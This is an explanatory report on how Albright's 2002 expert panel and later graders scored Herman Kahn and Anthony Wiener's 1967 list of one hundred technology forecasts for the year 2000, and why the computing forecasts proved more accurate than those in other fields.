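# Albright's 2002 grading of Kahn and Wiener's technology forecasts for the year 2000

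## What Kahn and Wiener forecast in 1967

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one hundred technology forecasts in 1967. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight technical experts grade them. The panel judged that fewer than half had come true by the end of the twentieth century, but that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. This contrast is the main reason people who study long-range forecasts, those about events ten or more years ahead, still return to the list.

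### The authors and the commission behind the book

Kahn (1922–1983) trained as a physicist and became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the research organisation of the US Air Force. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, which soon employed at least 80 people. The institute first worked on military and international questions, but by the mid-1960s Kahn was turning from war to the long-term future. *The Year 2000*, the book he wrote with Wiener, made him the best-known figure in the new field of futurology. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2016) describes the book as a compilation of five years of Hudson's work on the future.

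Wiener joined Hudson in its first summer. In *Hudson Institute Mourns the Loss of Founding Member Anthony J. Wiener*, Singer remembered him as the colleague who balanced Kahn. Kahn liked to make an idea sound wild or outrageous, and Wiener would then show how it followed from facts people already accepted.

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts grew out of work for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In January 1964 the social psychologist Lawrence K. Frank proposed that the Academy set up a commission to think about American society in the year 2000. The sociologist Daniel Bell became its chairman, and its thirty or so members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the economist Wassily Leontief and Kahn himself. At their first full meeting, in October 1965, the members decided that they needed "baselines", a compilation of likely and possible developments to use as a starting point for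 discussing policy, and they gave Kahn the job. The Hudson Institute's papers for the Commission projected population, literacy and national income, among other things, and sketched several "alternative worlds" that might result.

In an interview with Knatz, the historian Jenny Andersson placed the high point of future research in the mid-1960s, when its methods were spreading from military planning to civilian government. Kahn's career had followed the same path.

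Bell was wary of the technology forecasts, the part of the work that later drew the most attention. He introduced the Commission's first papers in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*. He complained there that public interest in the future had fixed on gadgets, and wrote that no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology. Kahn and Wiener first published their hundred innovations in an article in the same issue, and the book followed later that year.

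### The three lists

The technology lists fill about six pages of the book, in the discussion of one of thirteen long-term trends. Table XVIII contains the hundred forecasts, all innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" in the last third of the century. Table XIX adds twenty-five "less likely but important possibilities". Table XX has ten "far-out possibilities", which they did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever.

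Kahn and Wiener required each of the hundred innovations to make a significant difference by itself, and they excluded obvious minor improvements on what existed in 1967. An innovation could qualify because it would be spectacular, like rockets that crossed an ocean in half an hour, because many people would use it, like paper clothes, or because it would matter a great deal to the few who needed it, like a convenient artificial kidney.

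Kahn and Wiener also ordered the hundred deliberately. They thought most readers would accept numbers 1 to 25 as progress, but conceded that even lasers might speed up the arms race by making missile defence possible. Numbers 26 to 50 are innovations that a government might prefer to discourage, such as nuclear explosives for mining or new surveillance techniques. They included the last fifty because they found them interesting and wanted to show how easily one could fill a list of a hundred. In a note they thank four people for suggestions, and they mention no survey or model.

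The eight entries below, which keep close to the *Daedalus* wording, give an idea of the range.

| No. | Entry | What a grader has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Whether the service exists |
| 83 | Very small, long-lasting, battery-operated television receivers for less than $20 | The price, and whether it means 1967 dollars |
| 88 | Rapid, high-quality black and white copying for less than 1 cent a page, with colour to follow | The cost per page, and how good the colour must be |
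| 40 | Capability to choose the sex of unborn children | How reliable the method must be |
| 35 | Human hibernation for months to years | Whether anyone has done it |
| 99 | Artificial moons and other methods of lighting large areas at night | Whether floodlights count as "other methods" |
| 31 | Some control of weather or climate | How much control is "some" |
| 66 | New techniques for keeping physically fit or acquiring physical skills | Whether any new exercise would fail to count |

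Number 35 had a high risk of failing, while number 66 had almost none, since it is hard to imagine thirty-three years passing without anyone devising a new way to keep fit. A hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true by their date, counts the two equally.

Kahn and Wiener also expressed likelihood differently in the two printings. In *Daedalus*, they used "likely" in the list's heading and wrote in the text that innovation in these areas would "almost certainly" occur. In the book, they changed the heading to "very likely" but called innovation in the same areas "probable" in the text. Some entries changed slightly too. Number 71, on cheap worldwide communication, has "using" satellites, lasers and light pipes in the article and "perhaps using" them in the book. These changes hardly affect what the entries describe, but they suggest that Kahn and Wiener had no fixed scale in mind when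 they chose words such as "likely" and "probable".

### Where artificial intelligence stood

"True" artificial intelligence is the first entry in Table XIX, which lists less likely possibilities. Kahn and Wiener therefore took seriously the idea that it might exist by 2000, but thought it substantially less likely than any of the hundred innovations Albright's panel later graded, including months-long human hibernation. The panel did not grade "true" AI.

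Three of the hundred forecasts come closest to the subject. Number 28 is the general use of automation and "cybernation", or computer control of machines and processes, in management and production. Number 55 is the extensive use of robots and of machines "slaved" to humans, which follow an operator's movements. Number 76, the most ambitious, is the widespread use of computers for intellectual and professional help. Its examples include translation, teaching, medical diagnosis, traffic control and crime detection, and it ends with the computer serving, "to some degree", as a general intellectual collaborator.

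Entry 76 is awkward to grade because it is so broad. One of its examples is computation, which computers were already doing in 1967, but it also covers the far more ambitious idea of a machine that could collaborate on intellectual work in general. The panel had to give both a single grade. Even at its most ambitious, the entry describes assistance to people, and Kahn and Wiener listed "true" artificial intelligence separately, in the other table.

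### Whether the lists are predictions

Anyone who grades the hundred items as forecasts must account for Kahn and Wiener's statement, near the front of the book, that it was not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future". Bell wrote in his introduction that the book sketched the constraints within which a society makes its choices and was not an exercise in prophecy. These statements fit Kahn's earlier practice. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Kahn treated his scenarios of nuclear war as hypothetical sequences of events, much like the synopsis of a play. He used them for planning and saw no need for probabilities in them.

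The denial holds for most of *The Year 2000*, because most of the book consists of what Kahn and Wiener called "surprise-free projections". They identified long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, such as urbanisation and the growth of scientific knowledge. They grouped the century's events into blocks of thirty-three years to see how the pattern had changed from one block to the next. Then they projected measurable quantities forward, adjusting each for the theory and evidence that shaped expectations at the time. The adjustment could be large. Plain extrapolation gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, while their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. They used such projections to build a "Standard World" and eight "canonical variations" on it, some more integrated, some more inward-looking and some in greater disarray.

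A surprise-free projection deliberately leaves out major wars, revolutions, depressions and new mass movements. Kahn and Wiener did not claim that theirs was likely, because they thought it would be very surprising if thirty-three years passed without many surprises. They asked the reader to imagine a thousand possible futures, one of which could be more probable than any other and still have a chance of much less than one in a hundred. If its chance were 0.5%, for example, the other 999 would average about 0.1% each. The projection would then be about five times as probable as a typical alternative, but it would still have a 99.5% chance of being wrong. Showing that the real year 2000 looked different therefore does not refute a claim that one future was more probable than any other.

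In their technology lists, Kahn and Wiener called each of the hundred innovations likely on its own. The forecasts were not mutually exclusive, so satellite broadcasting to the home could arrive whether or not artificial moons did.

Muehlhauser makes the most careful case for treating the lists as predictions. He thinks the denial covers the large scenarios, which were Kahn and Wiener's main concern, but not the many concrete claims they made along the way. Bell's account of the assignment supports him, since the Commission had asked Kahn for likely developments as well as possible ones. His reading also fits Kahn and Wiener's view that a long-range study could sometimes anticipate a problem early enough for planning, especially where the outcome depends on large, aggregate trends, which are the book's chief subject. Elsewhere they gave dates. They suspected that construction of fast-breeder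 reactors, nuclear plants that produce more fuel than they use, would start in the mid-1970s and become widespread in the 1980s and 1990s.

The strongest evidence that Kahn and Wiener meant the entries as forecasts is how they sorted the lists. They separated innovations they thought probable from others whose success by 2000 seemed "substantially less likely", listed separately ten they did not expect at all, and put numbers on their confidence. There would be little point in this sorting unless an entry could succeed or fail by a date.

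Kahn and Wiener's wording suggests that each of their hundred forecasts required a technology to succeed by 2000. They wrote that each item could reasonably count as an innovation, revolution or breakthrough in itself. When they introduced the less likely possibilities, they spoke of "technological success by the year 2000", which implies that success was the test for the hundred as well. They also spoke of "areas" in which innovation would occur, which could be read as a weaker claim that only required progress. On that reading, some useful research on hibernation would be enough for number 35.

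Kahn's other writing from the period both cautions against prediction and defends it. In a chapter on "alternative world futures", published in 1968, he listed six aims for the approach, including stretching the imagination and improving communication but not forecasting, and he later warned against using a scenario as a predictive device. But he also argued that many important aspects of the future are predictable and may be worth trying to predict. He sorted the influences on the future into six categories, from the relatively stable to the incalculable, and put technology in the second, with population and natural resources, among the things that change slowly. Muehlhauser considers these views consistent. On his reading, Kahn thought that some things are more predictable than others, and that a scenario of the whole world mixes the more and less predictable so thoroughly that nobody can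 say which scenario is the most likely. A list of separate technologies avoids much of that difficulty.

It is less clear how much thought Kahn and Wiener put into each forecast. They explained that when they offered to bet on a statement, they meant to show how sure they felt, not usually "just how educated our educated guess is". They could therefore have meant a forecast sincerely but done little work on it, which would fit their remark about how easily one could fill the list. Muehlhauser acknowledges that he may have misread their intentions, and that the technology predictions seem secondary to the surprise-free projections.

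Other readers have mostly taken the lists as forecasts with little hesitation. Rodriguez (2015), in *Commission on the Year 2000*, an exhibit from the Academy's archives, describes newspaper articles that presented disposable paper clothing and the payment of bills by computer as findings of the Commission. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay checked the *Daedalus* list against events and took it as a statement of what would "almost certainly" happen by the end of the century. Martin (2012) described the book as "brimming with forecasts" in the *New York Times* obituary, *Anthony J. Wiener, Forecaster of the Future, Is Dead at 81*. The Hudson Institute, in the notice that carries Singer's tribute to Wiener, credited the book with having forecast home computers, online banking and videoconferencing.

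## How Albright's panel graded the forecasts

Richard Albright had a professional interest in how well people can plan for new technology. He worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone-equipment maker Lucent Technologies, and later ran his own consultancy. In 2003 he and a co-author, Kappel, described Lucent's technology roadmaps, which charted a product line's markets, products and technologies along a timeline. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, count that account among the works that shaped the modern practice. Lucent's planners forecast how costs would fall with experience and marked when they expected to learn whether their main assumptions held. Albright's interest in the 1967 forecasts was similarly practical. In the summary that Bell Labs published, he asked what Kahn and Wiener's record could teach people forecasting the technologies then emerging.

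### The panel and its scale

Albright described the panel's eight members as technologists and futurists. According to Muehlhauser, they had experience in a range of scientific fields and came from both industry and universities. Each rated the forecasts independently, so they could not influence one another, but they also had no chance to agree beforehand on what a vague forecast meant.

They used a scale of five points.

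| Rating | Label | Meaning | Had it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A truly remarkable forecast that came true | Yes |
| 2 | Okay | A good forecast that came true | Yes |
| 3 | Not Yet | Something that might still happen | No |
| 4 | Oops | Simply wrong | No |
| 5 | What? | So wrong that the judge wonders what the forecasters were thinking | No |

Albright averaged the eight ratings for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser found this method reasonable enough that he saw little value in regrading the list himself.

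Ratings 1 and 2 meant that an innovation had appeared by the end of the century, and the other three meant that it had not. Within each group, judges chose a rating based on how impressive or foolish the forecast looked in hindsight. A judge who gave a 1 rather than a 2 was more impressed that Kahn and Wiener had foreseen the innovation, but no more certain that it existed. "Not Yet" covered both innovations that were about to arrive and those that might take another century. Both count as misses because Kahn and Wiener's deadline was the year 2000.

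### What the cut-off does

Albright averaged the ratings, so one judge's admiration for a forecast could offset another's view that it had not come true. The ratings below are invented to show this effect.

| Invented ratings from eight judges | Judges who say it happened | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, five 2s, two 3s | 6 | 2.125 | Miss |
| Seven 2s, one 3 | 7 | 2.125 | Miss |
| Four 1s, four 3s | 4 | 2.0 | Hit |

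In the second row, seven of the eight judges agreed that the innovation existed, but the forecast failed because none of them found it remarkable. In the last row, the judges split evenly over whether the innovation existed, and the forecast passed.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. A rating of 2 sits exactly on the cut-off and has no effect either way. Each 1 is one point below it, while a 3 is one point above, a 4 two points and a 5 three. A forecast therefore passes only if

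number of 1s ≥ (number of 3s) + 2 × (number of 4s) + 3 × (number of 5s).

Albright's cut-off meant that a forecast could pass only if at least half the panel said it had come true, and could fail even if seven of the eight judges said so. If he had instead counted a forecast as accurate whenever at least five judges gave it a 1 or a 2, every forecast that passed would still have passed, except any with exactly four 1s and four 3s, and others might have passed too. His cut-off therefore tends to lower the hit rate. It is hardest on safe, unexciting forecasts, which are unlikely to get enough 1s to outweigh a single dissenter.

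Muehlhauser notes a related objection in a footnote, which is that the ratings are ordinal. They rank the categories without fixing the distance between them, so strictly speaking one should not average them. An average treats the step from "Okay" to "Not Yet" as equal to the step from "Bingo" to "Okay", although only the first separates success from failure. Muehlhauser guesses that this makes little difference to the overall results. He did not have the raw ratings, so he could not try an alternative such as the most common rating for each forecast.

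His guess is reasonable for forecasts on which the panel was nearly unanimous, since any sensible method would grade those the same way. It is less reliable for forecasts with averages just above 2. In the first two invented cases the most common rating is 2, so both forecasts would have passed under the alternative. How much the choice of method matters depends on how many of the hundred forecasts had averages just above 2.

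### The overall result

Albright reported that the panel judged fewer than 50% of the forecasts "good and timely". In the Bell Labs summary, he wrote that more than 55–60% of the innovations had not occurred in the twentieth century, so at most 40–45% had. Muehlhauser, working from the full article, puts the hit rate at about 45%.

Muehlhauser also lists the forecasts at the two ends of the ranking. The four with the best ratings were:

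- cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local (number 71)
- pervasive business use of computers (number 74)
- direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers (number 82)
- multiple applications for lasers and masers, the microwave counterparts of lasers (number 1)

The four with the worst ratings were:

- human hibernation for months or years (number 35)
- nuclear explosives for excavation, mining, power generation and similar uses (number 27)
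- inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence (number 79)
- human hibernation for hours or days (number 19)

Some of the hundred forecasts overlap, so they are not a hundred separate tests of foresight. Two of the four worst are about hibernation, one for short periods and one for long. Anyone who could hibernate for months could presumably do so for a few days, so once the short version had failed, the long one was almost bound to fail too. Kahn and Wiener's one misjudgement therefore counts as two misses. Overlap can also work in their favour. Number 71 mentions lasers as a possible means of communication, which is also one of the laser applications listed in number 1.

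The nuclear entry failed for a different reason. Nuclear explosives already existed in 1967, and Kahn and Wiener forecast that people would use them for civilian purposes. Such a forecast can fail even if the engineering is feasible.

### Where the judges disagreed

According to Muehlhauser, who cites a table in Albright's article, the panel members differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had occurred. Some were evidently much stricter than others. Averaging the scores of only eight judges reduces the effect of one strict judge but does not remove it. If one judge changes a 3 to a 2, the average falls by 0.125, which is enough to turn a forecast with an average of 2.125 from a miss into a hit.

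Muehlhauser found that the panel agreed most on forecasts with a straightforward meaning, such as satellite broadcasts to the home, and least on ambiguous ones. His example of an ambiguous forecast is number 66, on new ways to keep fit. Read literally, it was almost certain to come true, but a judge who applied Kahn and Wiener's condition that each innovation make a significant difference could fairly reject it.

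Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a later study, notes that one can still judge an imprecise forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Kahn and Wiener's phrase "relatively extensive periods" in the hibernation entry is imprecise, but nobody had hibernated for any such period, so the wording made no difference. Graders can disagree when different readings give different answers. The study cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet would make that forecast come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 leaves almost nothing to interpret.

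Many of Kahn and Wiener's entries also leave unclear whether an innovation has to be in common use or merely possible. Kay, who went through the list informally in 1998 and gave no count, tended to require common use. He marked automated grocery and department stores as a failure because people did not want them, though he accepted that they were technically feasible. He also judged the forecasts of new power sources for fixed installations wrong because most power still came from burning fossil fuels. A more literal grader might have asked only whether any of the new sources was in service. Kahn and Wiener's phrase "technological success" is closer to the literal test, but they chose some innovations because many people would use them.

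Another set of forecasts gives an idea of how far apart competent graders can be. The futurist Andy Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he had helped to write in the 1990s, and more than a dozen professional colleagues then graded them too. On a five-point scale where higher was better, his average was 4.05 and theirs was 3.42. The gap was widest for forecasts about managing the world's environment and infrastructure, where he averaged 4.50 and they averaged 3.04. The averages were close for automation and information technology, at 3.56 for Hines and 3.68 for his colleagues.

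Hines had a stake in the result, and because 2025 was still sixteen years off, the graders were judging progress as well as wording. But he attributed part of the disagreement to words such as "widespread", "commonplace" and "routine", which the forecasters had never defined. Sometimes his own grade depended on a single word. He thought totally automated factories would probably exist by 2025 but doubted that they would be "common", so he marked that forecast as behind schedule. Another forecast said that machine learning would "mimic or surpass" human learning. Hines thought machines were on track to mimic it but not to surpass it, and he decided that the forecast required both. Albright's judges faced similar choices whenever an entry combined several claims, as in number 76, on computers as an aid to intellectual work.

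### Two later gradings of the same list

Hines later graded Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts as well, because he was surprised that the panel's figure was much lower than those from two other reviews and wanted to know why. He had rated 66% of his own 107 forecasts as on track. Edward Cornish, a former editor of *The Futurist*, had gone back after thirty years to 34 forecasts in a 1967 issue of the magazine and counted 23 of them, or 68%, as right. The forecasts Cornish checked were as old as Kahn and Wiener's, and he had marked each one either right or wrong.

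Hines set out to grade strictly and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. He concluded that his results were not much different from the panel's. This is some evidence that the low hit rate reflects the forecasts themselves rather than an unusually harsh panel or the quirks of averaging. However, his check was not independent, because he knew the panel's result before he started and Albright was a former client and colleague.

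Leonard Richardson gave full marks much less often than the panel did. In 2008 he graded all 135 entries in the three tables, including the less likely and far-out possibilities, and marked 27 as hits and 22 as partial hits. Twenty-one of the partial hits are among the hundred forecasts that the panel graded. Some of the 27 full hits may fall outside that hundred, so his hit rate for the hundred is at most 27%.

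The next table shows each grader's figure when partial hits count as zero, half a hit or a full hit. It treats the forecasts Hines called close as partial hits.

| Grading | Partial hits count for nothing | Partial hits count half | Partial hits count in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hines, the hundred | 49% | 61.5% | 74% |
| Richardson, the hundred | at most 27% | at most 37.5% | at most 48% |
| Richardson, all 135 entries | 20% | 28% | 36% |

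Counting partial hits as full hits adds 25 percentage points to Hines's hit rate for the hundred forecasts and 21 to Richardson's. Hines's rate rises from just under half to about three in four, which is higher than the rate Cornish found for the magazine's forecasts. The choice of grader matters about as much. Hines's rate is at least 22 points above Richardson's under all three rules, although both men graded the same forecasts after the deadline had passed.

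Albright's scale had no rating for a partial hit. A judge who thought an innovation had partly arrived had to choose between "Okay" and "Not Yet". If the panel split between those two ratings, the average was above 2 and the forecast counted as a miss. The panel's figure of about 45% is therefore best compared with the first column of the table, where it is close to Hines's 49% and well above Richardson's 27%.

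## Accuracy by field, and why computing did best

Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Albright reported that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

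Comparing computing with the overall hit rate of about 45% understates the gap between computing and the other fields, because the overall rate includes the computing forecasts. If 20 of the 100 forecasts were about computers and communication (an assumed round number), an 80% hit rate would give 16 hits. The other 80 forecasts would account for the remaining 29 hits, a hit rate of about 36%. Other assumptions give broadly similar results.

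| Assumed number of computing forecasts | Hits at 80% | Hits in the other eight fields | Hit rate in the other eight fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 37 of 90 | 41% |
| 15 | 12 | 33 of 85 | 39% |
| 20 | 16 | 29 of 80 | 36% |
| 30 | 24 | 21 of 70 | 30% |

If any of the eight came close to 50%, others must have done much worse. The figures also depend on where the boundaries between fields fall. Satellite broadcasting to the home, one of the panel's four best-rated forecasts, could belong to aerospace as easily as to communication. But moving a single hit would change little, since 15 out of 19 is still 79%.

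### The main computing forecasts

The table below covers nine of the main entries on computers and communication. The panel rated two of them, numbers 71 and 74, among its four best. The last column gives this report's own verdicts, not the panel's, based on a plain reading of each entry and on what people could buy or use by 2000.

| No. | What Kahn and Wiener forecast | What existed by 2000 | Verdict on a plain reading |
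|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Simple, inexpensive video recording and playing at home | Video recorders, on sale since the 1970s and common in homes | Came true |
| 71 | Inexpensive, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local | Optical-fibre and satellite links, though most home internet connections still used telephone lines | Came true |
| 72 | Practical "wired" video for telephone and television, and rapid facsimile | Cable television, fax machines and email, but few video calls from home | Partly |
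| 74 | Pervasive business use of computers to store, process and retrieve information | Computers in ordinary use in offices, banks and shops | Came true |
| 75 | Time-shared computers available to homes and businesses on a metered basis | Metered services had flourished and then declined | Partly |
| 76 | Widespread use of computers for intellectual and professional help | Some of the listed uses | Partly |
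| 81 | Personal pagers, perhaps pocket telephones, and other personal electronic equipment | Pagers, mobile phones, laptops and electronic organisers | Came true |
| 84 | Home computers to "run" the household and communicate with the outside world | Computers in about half of American homes, mostly online, but seldom running the household | Partly |
| 90 | Conference television | Videoconferencing rooms in many large companies | Came true |

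None of the nine computing forecasts failed completely. Their hit rate is 56% if partial successes count as misses and 100% if they count as hits, so the size of computing's lead depends partly on how the panel graded forecasts that combined several claims.

Number 75 describes the main way of sharing a computer in the 1960s. Many users connected to one large machine from their own terminals and paid for the time they used. Such services spread in the 1970s, but then computers became cheap enough for people to buy their own. Kay thought Kahn and Wiener foresaw much of what information technology would do, but that their main oversight was not expecting miniaturisation or such cheap processing. Number 84 does mention home computers, however.

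Number 76 had come true by 2000 for only some of its examples. Computers helped with literature searches, traffic control and engineering design. Free online translation existed but was rough, few doctors relied on a computer for a diagnosis, and no machine could serve as a general intellectual collaborator. By 2026 computers were used for all three. People translate text and speech by machine every day, doctors use AI to help read medical images, and AI systems work with researchers and have solved open problems in mathematics.

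### Albright's explanation

Albright argued that computing was more predictable because its underlying technologies were steadily becoming more capable and less expensive, and that anyone could have seen this in 1967. In 1965, Gordon Moore pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, an observation now known as Moore's law. A forecaster who expected such trends to last could reason that an application too expensive in 1967 would become affordable well before 2000.

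Albright also suggested that an innovation loop sustained the trends. Greater capability makes more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment, learn and contribute. Their work improves the technology further, and costs fall again. A supersonic airliner, by contrast, is so expensive to develop that few organisations can learn by building one.

Albright's advice to forecasters was to look for similar trends in the technologies now emerging. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) provide some support for it. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy as well as computer hardware. They then tested how well six proposed laws would have predicted later costs from earlier ones. The best was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It relates a product's unit cost to the total number produced so far:

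cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. A generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did almost as well.

These results suggest that cost trends can be useful to forecasters well outside computing, but they are weaker evidence on whether the innovation loop is real. Wright's law fits the idea that people lower costs by doing more of something, whereas Moore's law relates cost only to time. But if cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, the two laws predict the same costs, so a near tie between them cannot show which process is at work. Nagy and colleagues also predicted costs, while most of Kahn and Wiener's entries concern applications, and a forecaster can be right about what a technology will cost but wrong about what people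 will do with it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected exponential growth in computing and in almost everything else, and his record shows how a forecaster can go wrong with trends. Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, found that 7% of one list of Kurzweil's were accurate, although others had cited the same list as evidence of 86% accuracy. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu estimates that it was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

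Luu also criticises Kurzweil's forecasts about computers. Chip engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual performance gains, but Kurzweil extrapolated from past gains without examining what had produced them. The more accurate forecasters in Luu's comparison knew their subjects deeply, though Luu chose them from memory, which could have biased the comparison.

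### Other possible explanations

Kahn and Wiener may have been equally optimistic about every field, and computing may have been the one that kept up. Kay came close to this view a few years before Albright's study, arguing that someone who in 1966 had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, pharmacology and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only area where the same method would have underestimated the pace.

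Albright thought that steady trends in computing made accurate forecasts possible, while Kay thought that simple extrapolation would have fallen short. A high hit rate fits both views, because an innovation that arrived decades early counted as much as one that arrived in 1999. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of change could therefore still do well.

Transport also had an impressive trend in 1967. Kay points out that people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and could fly across in six hours thirty years later, but the flight was essentially the same in 1999. A visible trend was therefore not enough to make a field predictable. Computing's trend continued, but nobody could observe that in 1967, when the trend Moore described was less than ten years old. Albright's innovation loop could explain why it continued, but he proposed the loop after the fact, and there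 is no sign that Kahn and Wiener relied on anything like it. They called all hundred innovations "very likely" and did not single out those in computing as safer.

Earlier forecasts also suggest that high hopes for computers were common by 1967. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises a 2004 paper by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho, who studied forecasts about computers published between the mid-1940s and 1964. Experts underestimated computers only before 1950. Expectations then soared, and the forecasts held up because sales soared too. Schnaars and Carvalho describe the 1950s as wildly optimistic and the years from 1958 as more realistic.

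Some of the computing forecasts may also have been easy. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so predicting pervasive business use took little foresight. Muehlhauser notes that the list has no baseline, such as a poll of experts from the time on how likely each innovation was. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the 80% an ordinary well-informed person would have achieved. Broad wording is a weaker explanation, because other fields had vague entries too. "Some control of weather or climate" is at least as vague as any computing entry, and satellite broadcasting to the home, which the panel rated highly, was one of the clearest forecasts on the list.

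Each field had so few forecasts that luck could have played a part. Suppose all hundred forecasts were equally likely to succeed and 45 did. The chance that a given field would have a hit rate of at least 80% is then about 1 in 2,100 if it had 20 forecasts, 1 in 290 if it had 15, and 1 in 47 if it had 10. Albright had nine fields, so the chance that at least one would reach that rate is roughly nine times higher. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if the field had 20 forecasts, but a plausible one if it had only 10. These odds also treat the forecasts as independent, but several depended on the same fall in the cost of communication, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the odds suggest.

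Many forecasts in other fields needed more than working technology to come true. Undersea colonies and interplanetary travel would have required enormous sums, mostly from governments, and Kay's example of automated stores shows that customers could reject something feasible. Businesses and households bought computers a few at a time and for their own reasons, so no single decision could stop computing's development. But forecasts about communication could also fail because of demand. According to the IT History Society's article, the telephone company AT&T greatly overestimated demand for its Picturephone, a video telephone, and greatly underestimated demand for mobile phones.

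### Whether later studies find the same pattern

The closest comparison is Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), which covers 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five authors or groups who wrote between 1991 and 2000. One source was a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists independently graded the forecasts within their expertise, making 637 assessments in all. Their scale ran from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit in between. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose a grade based on the prevailing opinion, the judges' expertise and the published evidence, whereas Albright had averaged the scores.

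The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts on information technologies averaged 0.87, while the 43 on physical technologies averaged 0.65.

| Group | Category | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Information | Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Information | Command and control | 0.81 |
| Physical | Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
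| Physical | Protection | 0.67 |
| Physical | Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Physical | Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti also found that 36 of the 38 forecasts on information scored at least 0.5, as did 30 of the 43 on physical technologies. If both groups were equally predictable, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. When they required a score above 0.5, the counts fell to 32 and 27, and the probability rose to 3.5%.

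This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond one list, but it has weaknesses. Kott and Perconti knew Albright's result, and they formed the two groups after comparing the averages for the seven categories. The lowest category also contains two pairs of contradictory forecasts. One author expected laser weapons on aircraft and another expected none, and two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in the same way. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely true. If exactly one was, leaving out all four would raise the average for physical technologies only to about 0.67, so the gap would remain.

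Kott and Perconti's definition of success also helps test the explanation based on demand. They counted a technology as available if someone in any technologically developed country had built a complete system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Forecasts of physical technologies still did worse, even though an army did not have to adopt a technology widely for it to count, so lack of demand for finished products cannot explain the whole difference. Lack of money might explain some of it, since developing a new weapon to that stage is expensive. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons for the gap were "far from obvious".

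In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts from many sources, made with different methods. They verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, which is similar to the advantage Albright found for computing. Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

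Their results are of little use for judging forecasts as long-range as Kahn and Wiener's, because they removed horizons of more than twenty years as outliers, as Kott and Perconti note. Success rates were 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. They counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time horizon, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years in either direction.

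In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, Mullins applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead. She checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, where 12 of the 32 she could verify succeeded. Her sample cannot be used to compare computing with other technologies, because she put all technology in one category. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time (47 of 128), compared with 41% for demographics, 40% for natural resources and 18% for the economy. Only the economy's rate was significantly different, statistically, from those of the other subjects.

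Her findings bear more directly on Albright's advice to look for trends. Forecasts that extrapolated measured quantities succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. However, the expert forecasts all came from one document, and half of the successful extrapolations came from another, a NASA study of space. The other two documents that used extrapolation had 19 successes in 50 forecasts, or 38%, the same rate as forecasts from models. The apparent advantage of trends may therefore be partly due to what a few documents covered and who wrote them.

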